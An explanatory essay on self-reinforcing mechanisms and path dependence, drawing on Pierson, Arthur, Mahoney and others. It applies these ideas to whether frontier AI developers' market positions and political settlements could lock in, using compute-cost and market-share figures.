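# Self-reinforcing mechanisms that sustain arrangements after an AI-era juncture

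## What holds an arrangement in place after a turning point

Self-reinforcing mechanisms are processes that make a social arrangement more likely to continue the more established it becomes. An arrangement is any pattern that could have been otherwise and now persists, such as a company's position in a market, a rule, an institution or a distribution of power. Social scientists learned much of what they know about these mechanisms by studying cases such as typewriter keyboards, party systems and pensions. The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) may also settle which companies lead an industry, which rules bind them and who holds power. How long any such outcome lasts will depend on what sustains it.

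Arrangements often persist for different reasons than the ones that created them. The standard railway gauge, the distance between the rails, goes back to the English engineer George Stephenson. The EH.net article *Path Dependence* points out that none of the gauge-specific equipment of the early nineteenth century remains in use. The gauge survives because track and wheels wear out at different times, and whoever replaces one has to match the other. Stephenson's reasons for choosing the gauge no longer sustain it, and the need to match would have preserved a somewhat wider gauge just as well.

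The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe used the term "historical causes" for explanations in which an event sets off a pattern that then reproduces itself, even though the event never recurs. Pierson (2000) built much of the modern political theory of persistence on this idea in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*. Pierson argues that an analyst who looks only at present conditions sees a snapshot of a process that unfolds over time. The analyst needs to find both the triggering event and the mechanism that reproduces the pattern, and evidence about one is of little use in finding the other.

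### Junctures, paths and increasing returns

A critical juncture is a fairly short period in which several outcomes are possible and the one chosen shapes what follows. The political scientists Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier defined it more cautiously, as a period of significant change that takes different forms in different countries and is "hypothesized to produce distinct legacies" (quoted in Beyer's German review *Pfadabhängigkeit ist nicht gleich Pfadabhängigkeit!*, or "not all path dependence is alike"). Under their definition, the legacy still has to be shown. Thelen (1999) complained in *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics* that many studies of junctures never explained how their outcomes turned into lasting legacies.

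Some constraints loosen during a juncture, while others stay. Ferrara (2022), in *The Development of Political Institutions*, stresses that scholars of junctures never meant that "anything goes" in them. Small institutional differences that survive an upheaval can send two societies in different directions afterwards.

"Path dependence" is the usual name for what comes after the juncture, but people use the term to mean very different things. *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* lists meanings that run from "history matters" to lock-in, a large and lasting reduction in the number of likely outcomes. Pierson distinguishes two senses. The broad one, which comes from the historian William Sewell, is that what happened earlier affects what can happen later. For instance, an organisation that has enrolled 40% of its potential members is in a very different situation if the figure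 used to be 100% than if it used to be 10%. Sewell's definition doesn't imply that a path is hard to leave, and the early steps may even provoke a reaction in the opposite direction.

The narrow sense of path dependence comes from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who uses the term to mean that once a country has started down a track, "the costs of reversal are very high". She compares this to climbing a tree, where a climber can move from one branch to another but mostly stays on the branch where they started. Pierson adopts the narrow sense, which is the better choice for questions about duration because the broad sense is true of nearly everything.

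The narrow sense is based on the idea of increasing returns, in which the benefit of an option relative to its rivals grows as more people use it. Each step along the path then makes the next step in the same direction more probable and makes leaving harder. Because the benefit is relative, a standard can get worse in absolute terms and still increase its advantage over the alternatives if nobody is building track, tools or skills for them.

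The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that path dependence does not always need increasing returns, and Beyer reports his counterexample. Mechanical reapers spread much later in England than in the United States, although England had the early technical lead. English farmers had to plough their long-cultivated soil deep, and the machines worked badly on the furrows. This obstacle did not depend on how many farmers used reapers, so the delay came from an irreversible past and not from increasing returns. But Beyer also notes that the furrows did not reinforce their own effect. Once engineers improved the machines, English farmers adopted them too, and the two paths rejoined. Irreversibility can therefore delay an alternative for a long time, but it gives no reason to expect the alternative to become harder to adopt over time.

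### Where increasing returns come from

Most economic activity runs the other way. A coffee grower who keeps expanding ends up planting worse land, and the yield per hectare falls. The economist W. Brian Arthur, whose urn and adoption models showed how early accidents can settle an outcome, expected increasing returns mainly in knowledge-based technologies. As Pierson summarises him, Arthur traced them to four sources:

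- Large set-up or fixed costs. A producer can spread them over more output, so unit costs fall with scale, and anyone who has paid them has a strong reason to stick with one option.
- Learning effects. People get better at using a complex system by using it, and their experience prompts further improvements to it and to related products.
- Coordination effects. An option becomes more useful to each person as others choose it, above all when it depends on linked infrastructure, as cars depend on roads, repair shops and filling stations.
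- Adaptive expectations. People who fear being stranded with a losing option pick the one they expect to win, and by doing so help it to win.

The economic historian Douglass North extended all four from technologies to institutions. Setting up a new institution is expensive, people learn how to operate under it, they gain from following the same rules as everyone else, and they make plans that assume it will last. They also acquire the skills it rewards. North observed that if a society's rules make piracy profitable, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Institutions also lead to others that fit them, and the resulting network can be harder to change than any single institution. This was his answer to the old question of why poorly performing countries do not simply copy the arrangements of successful ones.

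Beyer discusses two critics of North's extension. Gerard Alexander, writing about democratic institutions, found that politicians often gain from revising the rules, that the rules are usually fairly easy to change, and that Arthur's sources of increasing returns apply to them only in part. Leipold would restrict increasing returns to conventions that enforce themselves, such as a language, a common currency or which side of the road people drive on. This would exclude rules that some people can gain by breaking and others have to monitor.

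Many laws depend on enforcement, so they fall outside Leipold's category of self-enforcing rules. People still invest in adapting to them, as when firms hire compliance staff and lawyers specialise. But these laws last only while someone keeps paying to enforce them, whereas a driving convention needs hardly any enforcement.

### Why politics is prone to self-reinforcement

Pierson's own contribution was to argue that politics is even more hospitable to these processes than the economy, because of four features.

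Much of politics is collective action. Laws and public goods benefit people whether or not they helped to create them, which tempts everyone to leave the effort to others, and political contests tend to have a single winner. Whether it makes sense to join a new party or coalition therefore depends on how many others will. This makes an organisation difficult to found, but once it is established, the same expectations help to sustain it. Pierson cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol, who traced every American voluntary association that had ever enrolled more than 1% of the population (half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it in the late 1990s. That is substantial continuity through a century of upheaval, though not permanence, and the count leaves out groups that never grew large.

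Politics is full of institutions whose rules bind even the people who dislike them. Force backs these rules, and a dissatisfied citizen usually cannot switch to a competitor as a customer could. Pierson counts both constitutions and ordinary policies as institutions, since both lead people to build careers, relationships and political identities around them.

Authority can also hold an arrangement in place. Those who have it can rewrite the rules to add to their own power, so a small initial advantage widens. Pierson treats this as a source of path dependence distinct from those of Arthur and North. It is hard to observe because the weaker side stops fighting openly when the imbalance becomes large enough, and an outsider may mistake defeat for consent.

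The last feature is opacity. Politics has no equivalent of a price, and many steps separate a vote or a law from its results. People interpret new information through their existing beliefs and tend to filter out what contradicts them, so mistaken beliefs can survive a good deal of evidence against them.

### Four reasons why people keep an arrangement going

The sociologist James Mahoney, in *Path dependence in historical sociology* (2000), distinguished four explanations of why an institution reproduces itself. Beyer discusses all four, Ferrara only those based on power and legitimation.

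In a utilitarian explanation, people keep an institution because each of them does better by staying than by switching. According to Beyer, Mahoney implicitly classes all research on path dependence in technology as utilitarian. Pierson names competition and learning as the two ways markets leave a bad path. Beyer adds low or predictable switching costs and expectations that turn against the established option.

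In a functional explanation, the institution survives because it serves a larger system. Mahoney regarded this as the most stable of the four mechanisms and expected that only an outside shock that changed the system's needs would undo it. Beyer thinks this overlooks damage from within. For example, a well in a dry region may, by supplying water, lower the groundwater it depends on.

In power explanations, an institution strengthens one group, which uses its strength to expand the institution and so becomes stronger still. Mahoney's example is William Roy's study of American business. Around 1830, a series of accidents put state enterprises on the defensive and helped private companies, and the new business class then used its influence to promote private enterprise. Mahoney expected such loops to break when the make-up of the elite changes or the groups below it gain strength.

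In a legitimation explanation, an institution persists because people believe it is proper. The institution itself sets the standard of what is proper, so people confirm that standard each time they reproduce the institution. Mahoney's example is the English labour law that American courts adopted and applied strictly, even though it no longer matched the more liberal outlook of America's own elite. The courts dropped it only in the 1930s, when collective bargaining had made a law of masters and servants look out of date. The loop ended because the rule visibly conflicted with its purpose. Beyer adds that rival traditions and interpretations can also end such a loop, since they remind people that the rule was a choice.

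The lists overlap without matching exactly. Ebbinghaus (2005), in *Can Path Dependence Explain Institutional Change?*, pairs coordination effects with the utilitarian view and institutional complementarity, where each of two institutions works better because the other is present, with the functional one. Extending that pairing to Pierson's features gives roughly the following:

| Mahoney's explanation | Mechanisms from Arthur and North | Pierson's feature of politics | What tends to reverse it |
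|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Set-up costs, learning, coordination, adaptive expectations | Collective action | Competition, learning, cheap switching, changed expectations |
| Functional | Complementary institutions | Dense institutions | A shock to the system's needs, harmful side effects |
| Power | None | Authority that enlarges power asymmetries | A changed elite, stronger opponents |
| Legitimation | None | Opacity, in part | Rival interpretations, conflict between a rule and its purpose |

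The bottom row, which pairs Pierson's mental maps with legitimacy, is the weakest match. Mental maps concern people's beliefs about what is true, while legitimacy concerns their beliefs about what is right. Someone can understand a regime fully and still think it rightful.

Each of these loops depends on people acting to sustain it. Mahoney and Thelen later wrote that nothing about institutions is automatic or self-reinforcing. Ferrara considers this an overcorrection, and his reading seems more useful. On his reading, those who gain from an arrangement have a reason to defend it, but they may not try or may not succeed.

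### Market positions and political settlements

Current AI models consist largely of parameters, a very large set of numbers that determine how a model responds to an input. Training adjusts these numbers step by step, using large amounts of data, until the responses become useful. Training and running a model both take computing power, or compute. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable models of their time. They usually keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. Publication is hard to undo because the developer cannot recall the copies.

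A frontier developer's market position, meaning its customers, revenue and lead in capability, is one arrangement that might outlast a juncture. Arthur's four sources are the natural candidates for what sustains it. Customers can leave if they accept the switching cost, which is whatever they lose by moving to an alternative. Rivals can also enter with something better, and investors will fund a rival that loses money if they expect it to profit later.

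Political and legal settlements differ from market arrangements because a better product does not displace a statute. They determine who may build or use AI systems, who is responsible for the harm they cause, and who controls the institutions that decide such questions. Pierson points out that the drawbacks of a change fall on the politicians who make it while its benefits arrive under a successor, and that designers of institutions often deliberately make them hard to change, as with unanimity rules in the European Union. But governments, unlike markets, can order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did with metric units. Pierson expects this to work mostly where coordination was the main obstacle and switching itself was easy.

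His contrast relies on a textbook market with many firms and independent buyers, and he concedes that high-technology products often don't fit it. Frontier AI, with few developers and enormous set-up costs, fits it badly. A market position can also become a political one. The business class in Roy's study first gained ground through a series of economic accidents, then used those gains to secure the conditions for further gains.

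## When self-reinforcement locks an outcome in, and when it fails to

Many advantages that grow with use still disappear. Whether a self-reinforcing process locks in an outcome depends on how strong the reinforcement is, how long it lasts and what works against it. A few simple models let us vary these factors one at a time.

### The Pólya urn

The best-known model of self-reinforcement is the Pólya urn. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw raises the chance of drawing that colour again from one half to two thirds. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, a single draw shifts that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the mix settles. As Pierson notes, it can settle at 99.9% red, at 0.01% red or anywhere in between.

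*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) illustrates four properties of self-reinforcing processes with an island where many cars arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. Each driver does better on the side that most others use, so eventually everyone drives on the same side. The outcome is unpredictable, because someone who knew all the drivers' preferences still could not tell which side would win. It is inflexible, because small payments to individual drivers will not make them switch once a side has won. It is nonergodic, because small accidents do not average out over time. A dog running into the road on the first day might permanently decide which side wins. The outcome is also possibly inefficient, because the winning side may not be the better one.

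The urn captures only some of this. Its balls have no payoffs, so it cannot show inefficiency. And because a colour's chance of being drawn equals its current share, the rival colour usually keeps a substantial place. Every final ratio is equally likely, so the chance that one colour ends up with more than nine tenths of the urn is only one in five. Pierson concedes in a note that models with just two possible outcomes are probably closer to most social cases.

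The urn also poorly models the idea that the order of events matters. *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page 2005) shows that drawing three reds and then a black is as likely as drawing a black and then three reds (one in 20), and that both sequences leave the same mix in the urn. An early draw has a large effect because the urn is nearly empty, but once the current mix is known, the order that produced it doesn't help predict later draws.

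### Arthur's adoption model

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, replaced the balls with people who arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half are type R and prefer A, and the other half are type S and prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

To see how this works, suppose that a type R user gets 10 from A and 8 from B, that a type S user gets 8 from A and 10 from B, and that every earlier adopter adds 0.1 to an option's value. If A has 60 adopters and B has 45, a type S user gets 14 from A and 14.5 from B, and chooses B. If A has 70 and B still has 45, the same user gets 15 from A and switches to it. Only the size of the lead matters:

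| A's lead in adopters | What type R gains by choosing A over B | What type S gains by choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 10 | 3 | −1 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 12 | 8 |

Once A leads by more than 20 users, both types choose A, and every new user lengthens the lead. The same holds for B. Until then, the lead moves up or down by one depending on which type of user arrives. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online exposition, treats this as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, points from which the walk cannot return. Arthur proved that the walk eventually reaches one of them. With these numbers, that takes a little over 400 users on average, and an option that is 10 users ahead wins about three times in four.

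The table also shows how large a subsidy is needed for a reversal. At a lead of 30, a subsidy of just over 1 per user brings type S back to B. At a lead of 100, a subsidy of 7 changes nobody's choice, while a subsidy of 13 sends every new user to B. Arthur saw this as a trap for governments that want to keep two such options in balance, such as road and rail, because a small subsidy to the weaker option has no effect and a large one may drive out the stronger.

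These results depend on Arthur's assumptions. In his model, users must choose when their old equipment wears out, so they cannot wait for an option to improve. Later adoptions do not change what a user gets, and nobody owns either technology, so nobody can set its price. The results also require the bonus from adoption to keep growing. Arthur noted that if learning runs out and the benefits level off, the two technologies can share the market. In the example, if each option stopped improving after 15 adopters, the bonus could never exceed 1.5, which is less than the preference gap of 2. Type S users would then still choose B however many people chose A.

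### When the lead wears off

In Arthur's model an adopter's contribution lasts forever. Suppose instead, in an example that is not from Arthur's article, that both technologies move to a new product generation and only half of the lead survives, perhaps because half of the accessories and skills people built up do not fit the new version. A lead of 30 is enough for lock-in during the old generation, but it shrinks to 15 at the changeover, so type S users go back to B and the contest reopens. For the lock-in to survive the changeover, the lead has to exceed 40, or 200 if only a tenth of it carries over.

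How quickly the leader can rebuild its lead matters just as much. After lock-in every new user joins the leader, so raising the lead from 21 to 41 takes only 20 more users. If half the lead survives each changeover, the break-even point is 20 new users per generation. A locked-in leader that gains 100 per generation can stay ahead indefinitely, while one that gains 15 will eventually fall back below the threshold, however large its initial lead. If only a tenth of the lead survives, the break-even point rises to 180.

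Frontier developers release new models every few months, so anyone who claims that some mechanism will keep a developer ahead has to say how much of the advantage will outlast the current model. Data, buildings, customers' habits and employees' know-how may all outlast a model, but not equally long. A law, by contrast, stays in force until someone repeals it, although the expertise and the coalition behind it can fade.

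Page's essay includes a version of the urn, the Forgetting Process, in which each added ball is removed after a fixed number of draws. One ball of each colour always remains, so either colour can recover from any position. Page connects such cases to the Ergodic Theorem. Under this theorem, a process has the same long-run pattern wherever it starts if it has a finite number of states, the rules for moving between them never change, and every state can be reached from every other. Anyone claiming permanent lock-in therefore has to identify which of these conditions fails. A lead of 21 can never be reversed in Arthur's model, but most real leads probably can be, though it may take longer than anyone making plans today cares about.

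### Do markets correct their mistakes?

Another of Arthur's examples has only one type of adopter. The first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so chooses A. Everyone after that has even more reason to choose A. But B improves faster with use, and it would be the better choice for everyone if more than 30 people adopted it.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, asked who in this story knows the numbers. If the adopters know them and expect a large market, they can all choose B from the start. If nobody knows them, nobody could have done better. If only a few people know them, those people can profit by acquiring B, subsidising its first users and recovering the cost from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis compare such investors to a landowner who offers cheap leases to the first firms in a new district because rents will rise once other firms follow.

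Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life. In the second, people later regret the choice but could not have known better at the time. In the third, people knew of a better, feasible path but did not take it. Only the third degree is "remediable", and they argue that it is rare in markets, since a known improvement is also an opportunity for profit.

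Their main case is the contest between two videotape formats, Sony's Betamax and VHS, which earlier writers had presented as the victory of an inferior product. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. But its paperback-sized cassette held less tape than the larger VHS cassette, so VHS could always offer a better combination of picture quality and playing time. In the summer of 1977 the American company RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine for $1,000. Zenith, which sold Sony's format under its own name, cut its price to $996, but VHS was outselling Betamax within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

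Most of this argument is about whether lock-in is a mistake, not how long it lasts. A harmless convention can persist for centuries. But the videotape case is relevant to duration, because a product with an early lead and strong coordination effects quickly lost to a rival with committed owners and a feature that buyers wanted. Arthur's model leaves out such owners, and every frontier developer has them. Ownership also helps incumbents, who can cut prices and recruit partners too. Sony did both and still lost, but that doesn't mean every incumbent will.

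Pierson accepts that the argument has considerable merit for companies choosing products, but he argues that second-degree cases are still worth studying to explain why a society took a certain path, even if nobody could have avoided the mistake. He also points out that in several of the economic examples, such as the clustering of firms in one region, much of the benefit goes to other firms, so no single investor can gain enough to pay for a change of path.

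Pierson's most important reply concerns institutions. Nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital for one. The patents and capital markets that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on are themselves institutions that somebody had to build first. Politicians also have shorter time horizons than investors. Pierson cites David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 dismissed fixing the long-term finances of Social Security, the American public pension, because he did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

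Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) later wrote that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes had no empirical support in private markets, but that "less is known" about nonmarket settings. The two sides are therefore closer than the tone of the debate suggests. In a market, anyone who could profit from replacing an inferior outcome has a reason to try, but a bad law often has no such opponent, or has one who cannot collect the gains from replacing it.

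### Increasing returns without lock-in, and the reverse

Page's objection is a logical one. Increasing returns are neither sufficient nor necessary for history to determine where a process ends up.

To show that increasing returns are not sufficient, Page starts an urn with one maroon ball and two brown ones. Drawing a maroon ball adds one ball of each colour. Drawing a brown ball adds only brown balls: two in the first period, four in the second, six in the third, and so on. Both colours have increasing returns. A maroon ball on the first draw raises the chance of maroon on the next from 33% to 40%, and a brown one raises the chance of brown from 67% to 80%. Yet brown always takes over in the end because its returns are much larger. An observer who measured only maroon's increasing returns would greatly overestimate its chances.

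Page thinks petrol cars won because they had far larger increasing returns than steam or electric cars, and that they would win again if history were rerun a million times. Arthur thought instead that petrol gained a small, temporary edge between 1896 and 1898, which larger-scale production then magnified, and that a properly developed steam car might have been preferable. History ran only once, so the sales record alone cannot settle the disagreement. Settling it would require engineering evidence about how much steam cars could have been improved.

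Page shows that increasing returns are not necessary, using an urn with one ball each of red, maroon, green and brown. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, while green and brown support each other in the same way. Each draw makes its own colour less likely the next time. But if the first ball is red, the chance that the next is red or maroon rises from one half to three fifths, and the two pairs behave just like the two colours in a Pólya urn. Institutions that support one another can therefore persist together even if none of them strengthens itself.

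Page also argues that arrangements often persist more because they shut out alternatives than because they become more attractive. Easy profits from oil, for example, weaken a country's incentive to develop other industries. American health insurance shows both effects. During the Second World War, the government controlled wages but not benefits, so employers competed for workers by offering health cover. Workers came to expect it, and insurers built their businesses around employers, which made plans for individuals harder to establish. Calling all of this "increasing returns" would obscure how alternatives were closed off.

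Innovation can also make a locked-in market competitive again. Cantner and Vannuccini (2016), in *Innovation and Lock-in*, modeled a market in which an alternative gains share when it performs better than average. Success reinforces itself, but each alternative can also improve through innovation, which has decreasing returns. Under certain conditions, the market then moves away from monopoly. This result depends heavily on the parameter values they chose, so it shows that escape from lock-in is possible, but not how common it is.

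### Arrangements that weaken their own support

Beyer compared the mechanisms and concluded that some path-dependent arrangements are more durable than others. A coordination standard may hold for decades and then collapse quickly once people expect others to leave. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, retell a comparison by Thelen that supports this conclusion. Sweden and Italy both had a dominant party after the Second World War. The Swedish party kept its position through successful programmes and could still recruit and compete after it lost an election. The Italian party relied on patronage and virtually collapsed after its defeat, when the scandals came out.

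Greif and Laitin offer a general account of how an arrangement can cause its own decline. An institution is self-enforcing when each person does best by complying, given what they expect others to do. Whether this holds depends on background conditions such as wealth, the number of people involved and how much they care about the future. Game theorists usually treat these conditions as fixed parameters, but Greif and Laitin point out that the institution itself slowly changes some of them, which they call quasi-parameters. An institution reinforces itself if its effects on the quasi-parameters widen the range of circumstances in which people would still comply, and undermines itself if they narrow that range.

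People do not change their behaviour during this process, because compliance remains everyone's best choice after small shifts in a quasi-parameter. In Arthur's model, suppose that A's lead stays at 60 because old users drop out as fast as new ones arrive. Type S users then gain 4 by choosing A. Suppose also that A's dominance increasingly annoys them, lowering A's value to them by 0.5 a year. They all keep choosing A for seven years, and an observer who looks only at market share sees no change. In the eighth year they become indifferent, and in the ninth every new type S user chooses B.

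Greif and Laitin also criticise Pierson on this point. He shows that a programme's beneficiaries gain more from it over time, but he doesn't specify which conditions make the programme stable or how those conditions change. He also treats the forces that undermine an arrangement as coming from outside. Greif and Laitin think that every institution produces stabilising and destabilising effects at once, and that an analyst has to study them together. One of their examples is France, where the state took over directing the economy and bypassed local business associations, which withered. So when the left tried to revive local economies from below in the 1980s, it found no organised partners to work with.

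The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver apply similar reasoning to public policy, describing three ways in which a policy can lose support through its own effects. It can impose losses that organised groups did not foresee, and it can give politicians a chance to mobilise voters who are especially sensitive to losses. The range of alternatives people consider workable can also widen. The first two require someone to notice the losses and blame the policy for them, which is often difficult in politics.

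### Four questions for any claimed mechanism

Anyone who claims that a mechanism will keep an AI developer ahead or a political settlement in place should be able to answer four questions.

1. Does the advantage grow with use? A large market share doesn't show that it does, since a company may simply have a good product. The evidence has to show that further use widens the gap to rivals, and that the effect has not levelled off. For a law or an institution, the equivalent evidence is that people increasingly build careers, skills and organisations around it.

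2. How fast does it depreciate? The rate means little on its own. It has to be compared with how fast the leader can rebuild, and with how often a new product, an election or a change of officials reopens the choice.

3. Can rivals copy it? In the adoption example, suppose that half of the value each user adds to one option also reaches the other. The lead needed for lock-in then doubles from 20 to 40. If rivals can copy everything, no lead is large enough. Copying has a different effect on legal rules, because a rule that other countries adopt may become harder for any one of them to abandon.

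4. Does it provoke opposition? Customers may split their purchases among several suppliers, regulators may step in, and the losers from a political settlement may organise. Since behaviour can stay the same until just before it changes, the thing to measure is how close people are to leaving. That is hardest to find out where the arrangement has also made it costly to complain.

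## Set-up costs and economies of scale in computing power

Large set-up costs are the most visible of Arthur's four sources of increasing returns in AI, because frontier developers spend enormous sums before they serve any customers. The effect of these costs on how long an arrangement lasts is less obvious, because high entry costs can keep newcomers out of an industry without tying customers or countries to existing firms.

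A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm sells. A sunk cost is the part of a fixed cost that the firm could not recover by selling or renting out what it bought. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. With a fixed cost F, a marginal cost c and sales of q units, the average cost per unit is F/q + c.

Suppose a model costs $5 billion to build and $1 per unit to serve, where a unit is some standard amount of work. The average cost per unit is $6 at one billion units and $1.50 at ten billion. A rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the sales would have to charge four times as much to break even.

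Sunk costs make entry harder still. Once the $5 billion has been spent, the model's owner is better off selling at any price above $1 than closing. An entrant that foresees a price war down to $1 would never earn back its own $5 billion, so it may stay out even if current prices look profitable. How much of an AI budget is sunk depends on what the money bought. A company can't resell the computing time used in a training run, but it can rent out a data center it owns.

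### Paying the set-up cost again

Set-up costs don't give customers a reason to stay. If a better model appears at the same price, they can switch to it, and the owner of the computing infrastructure bears the sunk cost. Set-up costs favour the existing path only while the investment keeps its value.

Suppose the company in the example sells two billion units a year. If its model stays competitive for five years, the $5 billion is spread over ten billion units and the average cost is $1.50. If a better model supersedes it after one year, the average cost is $3.50. With a five-year life, a firm that enters in the second year has to spend $5 billion against a rival that has already paid and won't need to pay again for four years. With a one-year life, both firms have to spend $5 billion every year. The incumbent still has customers, revenue and cash, which may matter a great deal, but its past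 spending on training no longer protects it. Recurring set-up costs can therefore keep the number of firms in an industry small even as the firms themselves change.

Developers replace or update their frontier models very quickly. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic analysis of the market for AI models, Korinek and Vipra (2024) noted that each of the four leading developers had released or updated its best model within the previous three months.

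Chips last longer, and cloud companies, which rent out computing power, have typically spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts. The research group Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimates that AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year. At that rate the same money buys 2.2 times as much after three years and 3.7 times as much after five, so an old chip loses value even if it works perfectly. Sales shift to newer chips faster than that. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the H100, the American designer Nvidia's standard AI chip until recently, had dropped below a tenth of the company's AI revenue. But sales figures don't measure how many older chips are still running. Renting a chip for an hour cost about 30%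 more by May 2026 than at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI, and a shortage like that keeps older chips worth running.

Data-centre buildings and grid connections can last for decades, and neither depends much on whose chips or models are inside. An existing connection may gain value where power is scarce or local voters block new sites. But most of the money goes into servers, which age faster. A data centre drawing one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion to build and equip, and servers account for 60% of its total cost of ownership, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The largest American cloud companies similarly put about 60% of their capital spending into servers and the rest into data centres and networks, according to TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Quarterly Earnings Takeaways Q3 2025* (2025).

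### What the frontier costs

Epoch AI estimates that the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 (charted in Poleg, *The price of the frontier*). It had earlier projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research. A competitor that learns which experiments worked can skip many of them, so a follower can set up for less than the leader spent.

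Total budgets have since grown. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That budget covers serving customers as well as research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

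*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that four companies that own data centres, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, together made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion over the full year: $220 billion by Amazon, $195–205 billion by Google, $170 billion by Microsoft and $135–145 billion by Meta. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon's figure includes warehouses. Epoch AI points out that if these four and Oracle keep raising their investment on trend, it will consume all the cash their operations bring in. Further growth would then depend on reserves or on investors who expect it to pay off.

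To compare holdings of different chips, Epoch AI converts them into the number of H100s with the same peak computing speed. By its count, the same five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25% and Meta's at about 10%. All Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

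Use is much less concentrated than ownership:

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Approximate share of world compute in operation | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 11% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 10% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 7% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 6% | Meta |
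| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 4% | SpaceX |

The usage figures are Epoch AI's median estimates, and the shares assume a world total of 16 million. The estimates are very uncertain. Google DeepMind's plausible range is 1.0 to 2.5 million, so the top two could easily be in the opposite order. But even the largest user probably had little more than a tenth of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on.

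### The case for concentration, and the evidence against it

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of an AI model into a large fixed cost for the initial training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each area of use, and a low cost per use. The training cost produces economies of scale, as in the F/q formula. It also produces economies of scope, because one model can edit text, check code and plan holidays. The developer of such a model can recover the training cost from many industries, while a firm that builds a model only for lawyers has to recover the whole cost from them.

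Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip, meaning that one or a few firms end up with nearly all of it. Many digital platforms competed fiercely and at a loss for years before most failed and the few survivors earned monopoly profits. In AI, the rising cost of a competitive model reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. If customers pay $50 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, that surplus can support ten developers that each spend $5 billion a year. If each developer's spending rises to $20 billion and the surplus only doubles, it can support five. Korinek and Vipra do not claim to know whether costs or revenues will grow faster. They also think network effects are much weaker than on social platforms, since one chatbot user gains little when another joins.

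Their other concern is vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. A cloud company that also builds models could refuse to supply rival developers or favour its own model in its office software. Integration also has benefits, because a combined firm adds one profit margin where two separate firms would each add their own. In 2024 the worrying example was Microsoft, which was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models. OpenAI has since added Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon as providers, so it depends less on Microsoft for computing power.

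Korinek and Vipra also presented strong evidence against their fears. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had produced models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users choose the better of two answers. The top model's lead over the second was so small that users would prefer its answer only about 55% of the time.

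Prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running the models, a situation described as close to Bertrand competition. In the economist Joseph Bertrand's model, firms sell identical products and undercut one another until the price equals marginal cost. In the earlier example, the price would fall to $1 and every developer would lose its $5 billion. Near-Bertrand pricing is good evidence that no developer had locked in the market at that point, but weaker evidence about the future, because such losses also bring on shake-outs.

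By 2026, at least one developer was earning well above that level. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported that Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of the year against $8.9 billion of compute and infrastructure expense. Scale may have begun to protect the leaders, but a shortage of capacity could explain these earnings just as well. Bertrand's result holds only if each firm can serve everyone its lower price attracts, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply it grew three- or fourfold. Price competition could return if capacity catches up.

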